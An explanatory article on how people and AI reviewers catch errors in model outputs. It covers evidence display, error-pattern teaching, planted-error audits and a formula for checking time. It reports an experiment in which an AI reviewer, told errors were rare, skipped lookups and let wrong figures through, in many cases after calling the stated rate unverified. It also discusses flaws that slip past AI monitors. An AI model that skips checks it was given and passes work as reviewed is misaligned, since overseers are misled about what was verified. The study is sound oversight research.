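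The quotations may explain why the students caught so many errors. A student could compare a date with the filing in seconds, while people in the complementarity study often had only the model's reasoning. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of evidence more directly. People checked sentences from Gemini's answers with help from an AI fact-checker. Those who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and selected evidence did better when it was right and no worse when it was wrong.

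Jain and colleagues then had people check only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. With people checking, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when they worked unaided and 91.3 per cent when they saw the evidence. But the benefit of the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

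The court assistant showed its verdict along with the quotations, unlike the design that worked best for Jain and colleagues. The assistant's accuracy probably explains most of the overall gain, and the quotations may have limited the harm when it was wrong. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same assistant and hiding the quotations from one.

Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the model's. The teachers in the experiment with planted scores did this. Dong and colleagues report that seeing the LLM judge's comments afterwards reduced the teachers' average error against the reference from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. This method takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task first.

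### Telling reviewers where to look

A reviewer who can't check everything could concentrate on the kinds of question a model often gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide which kinds are worth teaching people about. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in that group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors in total, and gets 20 unit conversions wrong and 40 right, unit conversions have a coverage of 20 per cent and an error ratio of 0.5.

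In one study, researchers asked 20 people whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen people became better at predicting when the model would fail. Accuracy at these predictions rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics. But it fell in four subjects, from 64 to 12 per cent for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

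The study had no control group, and people saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A reviewer who predicts a failure must also still find the error and know the right answer. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in how accurately people answered with the model's help.

The descriptions came from GPT-3.5's failures, and better models may have fewer patterns of failure to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, covering 38 per cent of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, covering 11 per cent. If a model's remaining errors are spread over many kinds of question, a short list of warnings will not cover them.

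How much reviewers check also depends on how common they think errors are. A visible failure may briefly make programmers more careful, and a good reputation could make them less careful. Lijo tested the second possibility with the AI reviewer. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of the briefs were wrong (27/600).

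The true error rate was 30 per cent. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no errors got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3 per cent, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and 22.5 per cent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it had not become worse at recognizing errors. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, and 17.5 per cent of the briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

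This shows how one model behaved when its instructions included explicit costs, and people might respond differently. It is still relevant to systems in which one model reviews another's work, because a developer who tells the reviewing model that the writer is reliable could remove most of the benefit.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organization can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in the documents they review. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a batch of documents, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers caught about 60 per cent of both, so the batch contained about 50 real errors and the reviewers missed about 20 of them.

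*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI agents' work, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Testing each stage separately can mislead, because the reviewers never see the flaws that the monitors miss. If the monitors flag 80 per cent of the flaws for human review and the reviewers recognize 70 per cent of those, 44 per cent of all the flaws escape.

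Planted errors are often too easy to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into ten papers, and AI models quickly found almost all of the first set. To make the test harder, the researchers had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure, so the harder version tests for omissions more than substitutions. It also gives no false alarm rate, because nobody knows whether the other problems a model reports are real.

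Planting good errors also takes work. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but had to exclude 8, because the experts disagreed about the right score or could not have found the error from the video alone. Anyone who plants errors in real documents must also make sure they are all removed afterward.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo adapts a formula from the theory of search to calculate how long a reviewer should spend on each draft:

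t = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

- κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- q is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, in minutes.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error found in review.
- q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, which makes q† 0.85 per cent. The reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft if 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, and less than a minute if 1 per cent are. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error. A better model therefore saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce escaped errors until its error rate falls below q†.

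Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. If links to the exact line in the source cut κ to 2 minutes, the share of drafts that go out with an error falls to 0.34 per cent, and at an error rate of 10 per cent the check takes 6.8 minutes instead of 12.3. This is a good reason to require models to quote their sources, although the court study doesn't show how much the quotations helped.

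The formula assumes that reviewers know the error rate and stay equally alert however rare errors are. The low-prevalence effect makes the second assumption doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Lijo's AI reviewer didn't follow the formula. When given the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in 96 per cent of cases.

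Checking every output also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo cites GDPval, an OpenAI study of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a completed version. If an expert reviews everything, the process can be at most 3.7 times faster, even if the model produces perfect work instantly.

An organization that wants to stop checking needs evidence that errors are rare enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, it would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At the 4.5 per cent threshold in Lijo's experiment, checking about 67 would be enough. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that wrote the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so given the costs stated in the instructions, nobody needed to keep checking its work on that task.
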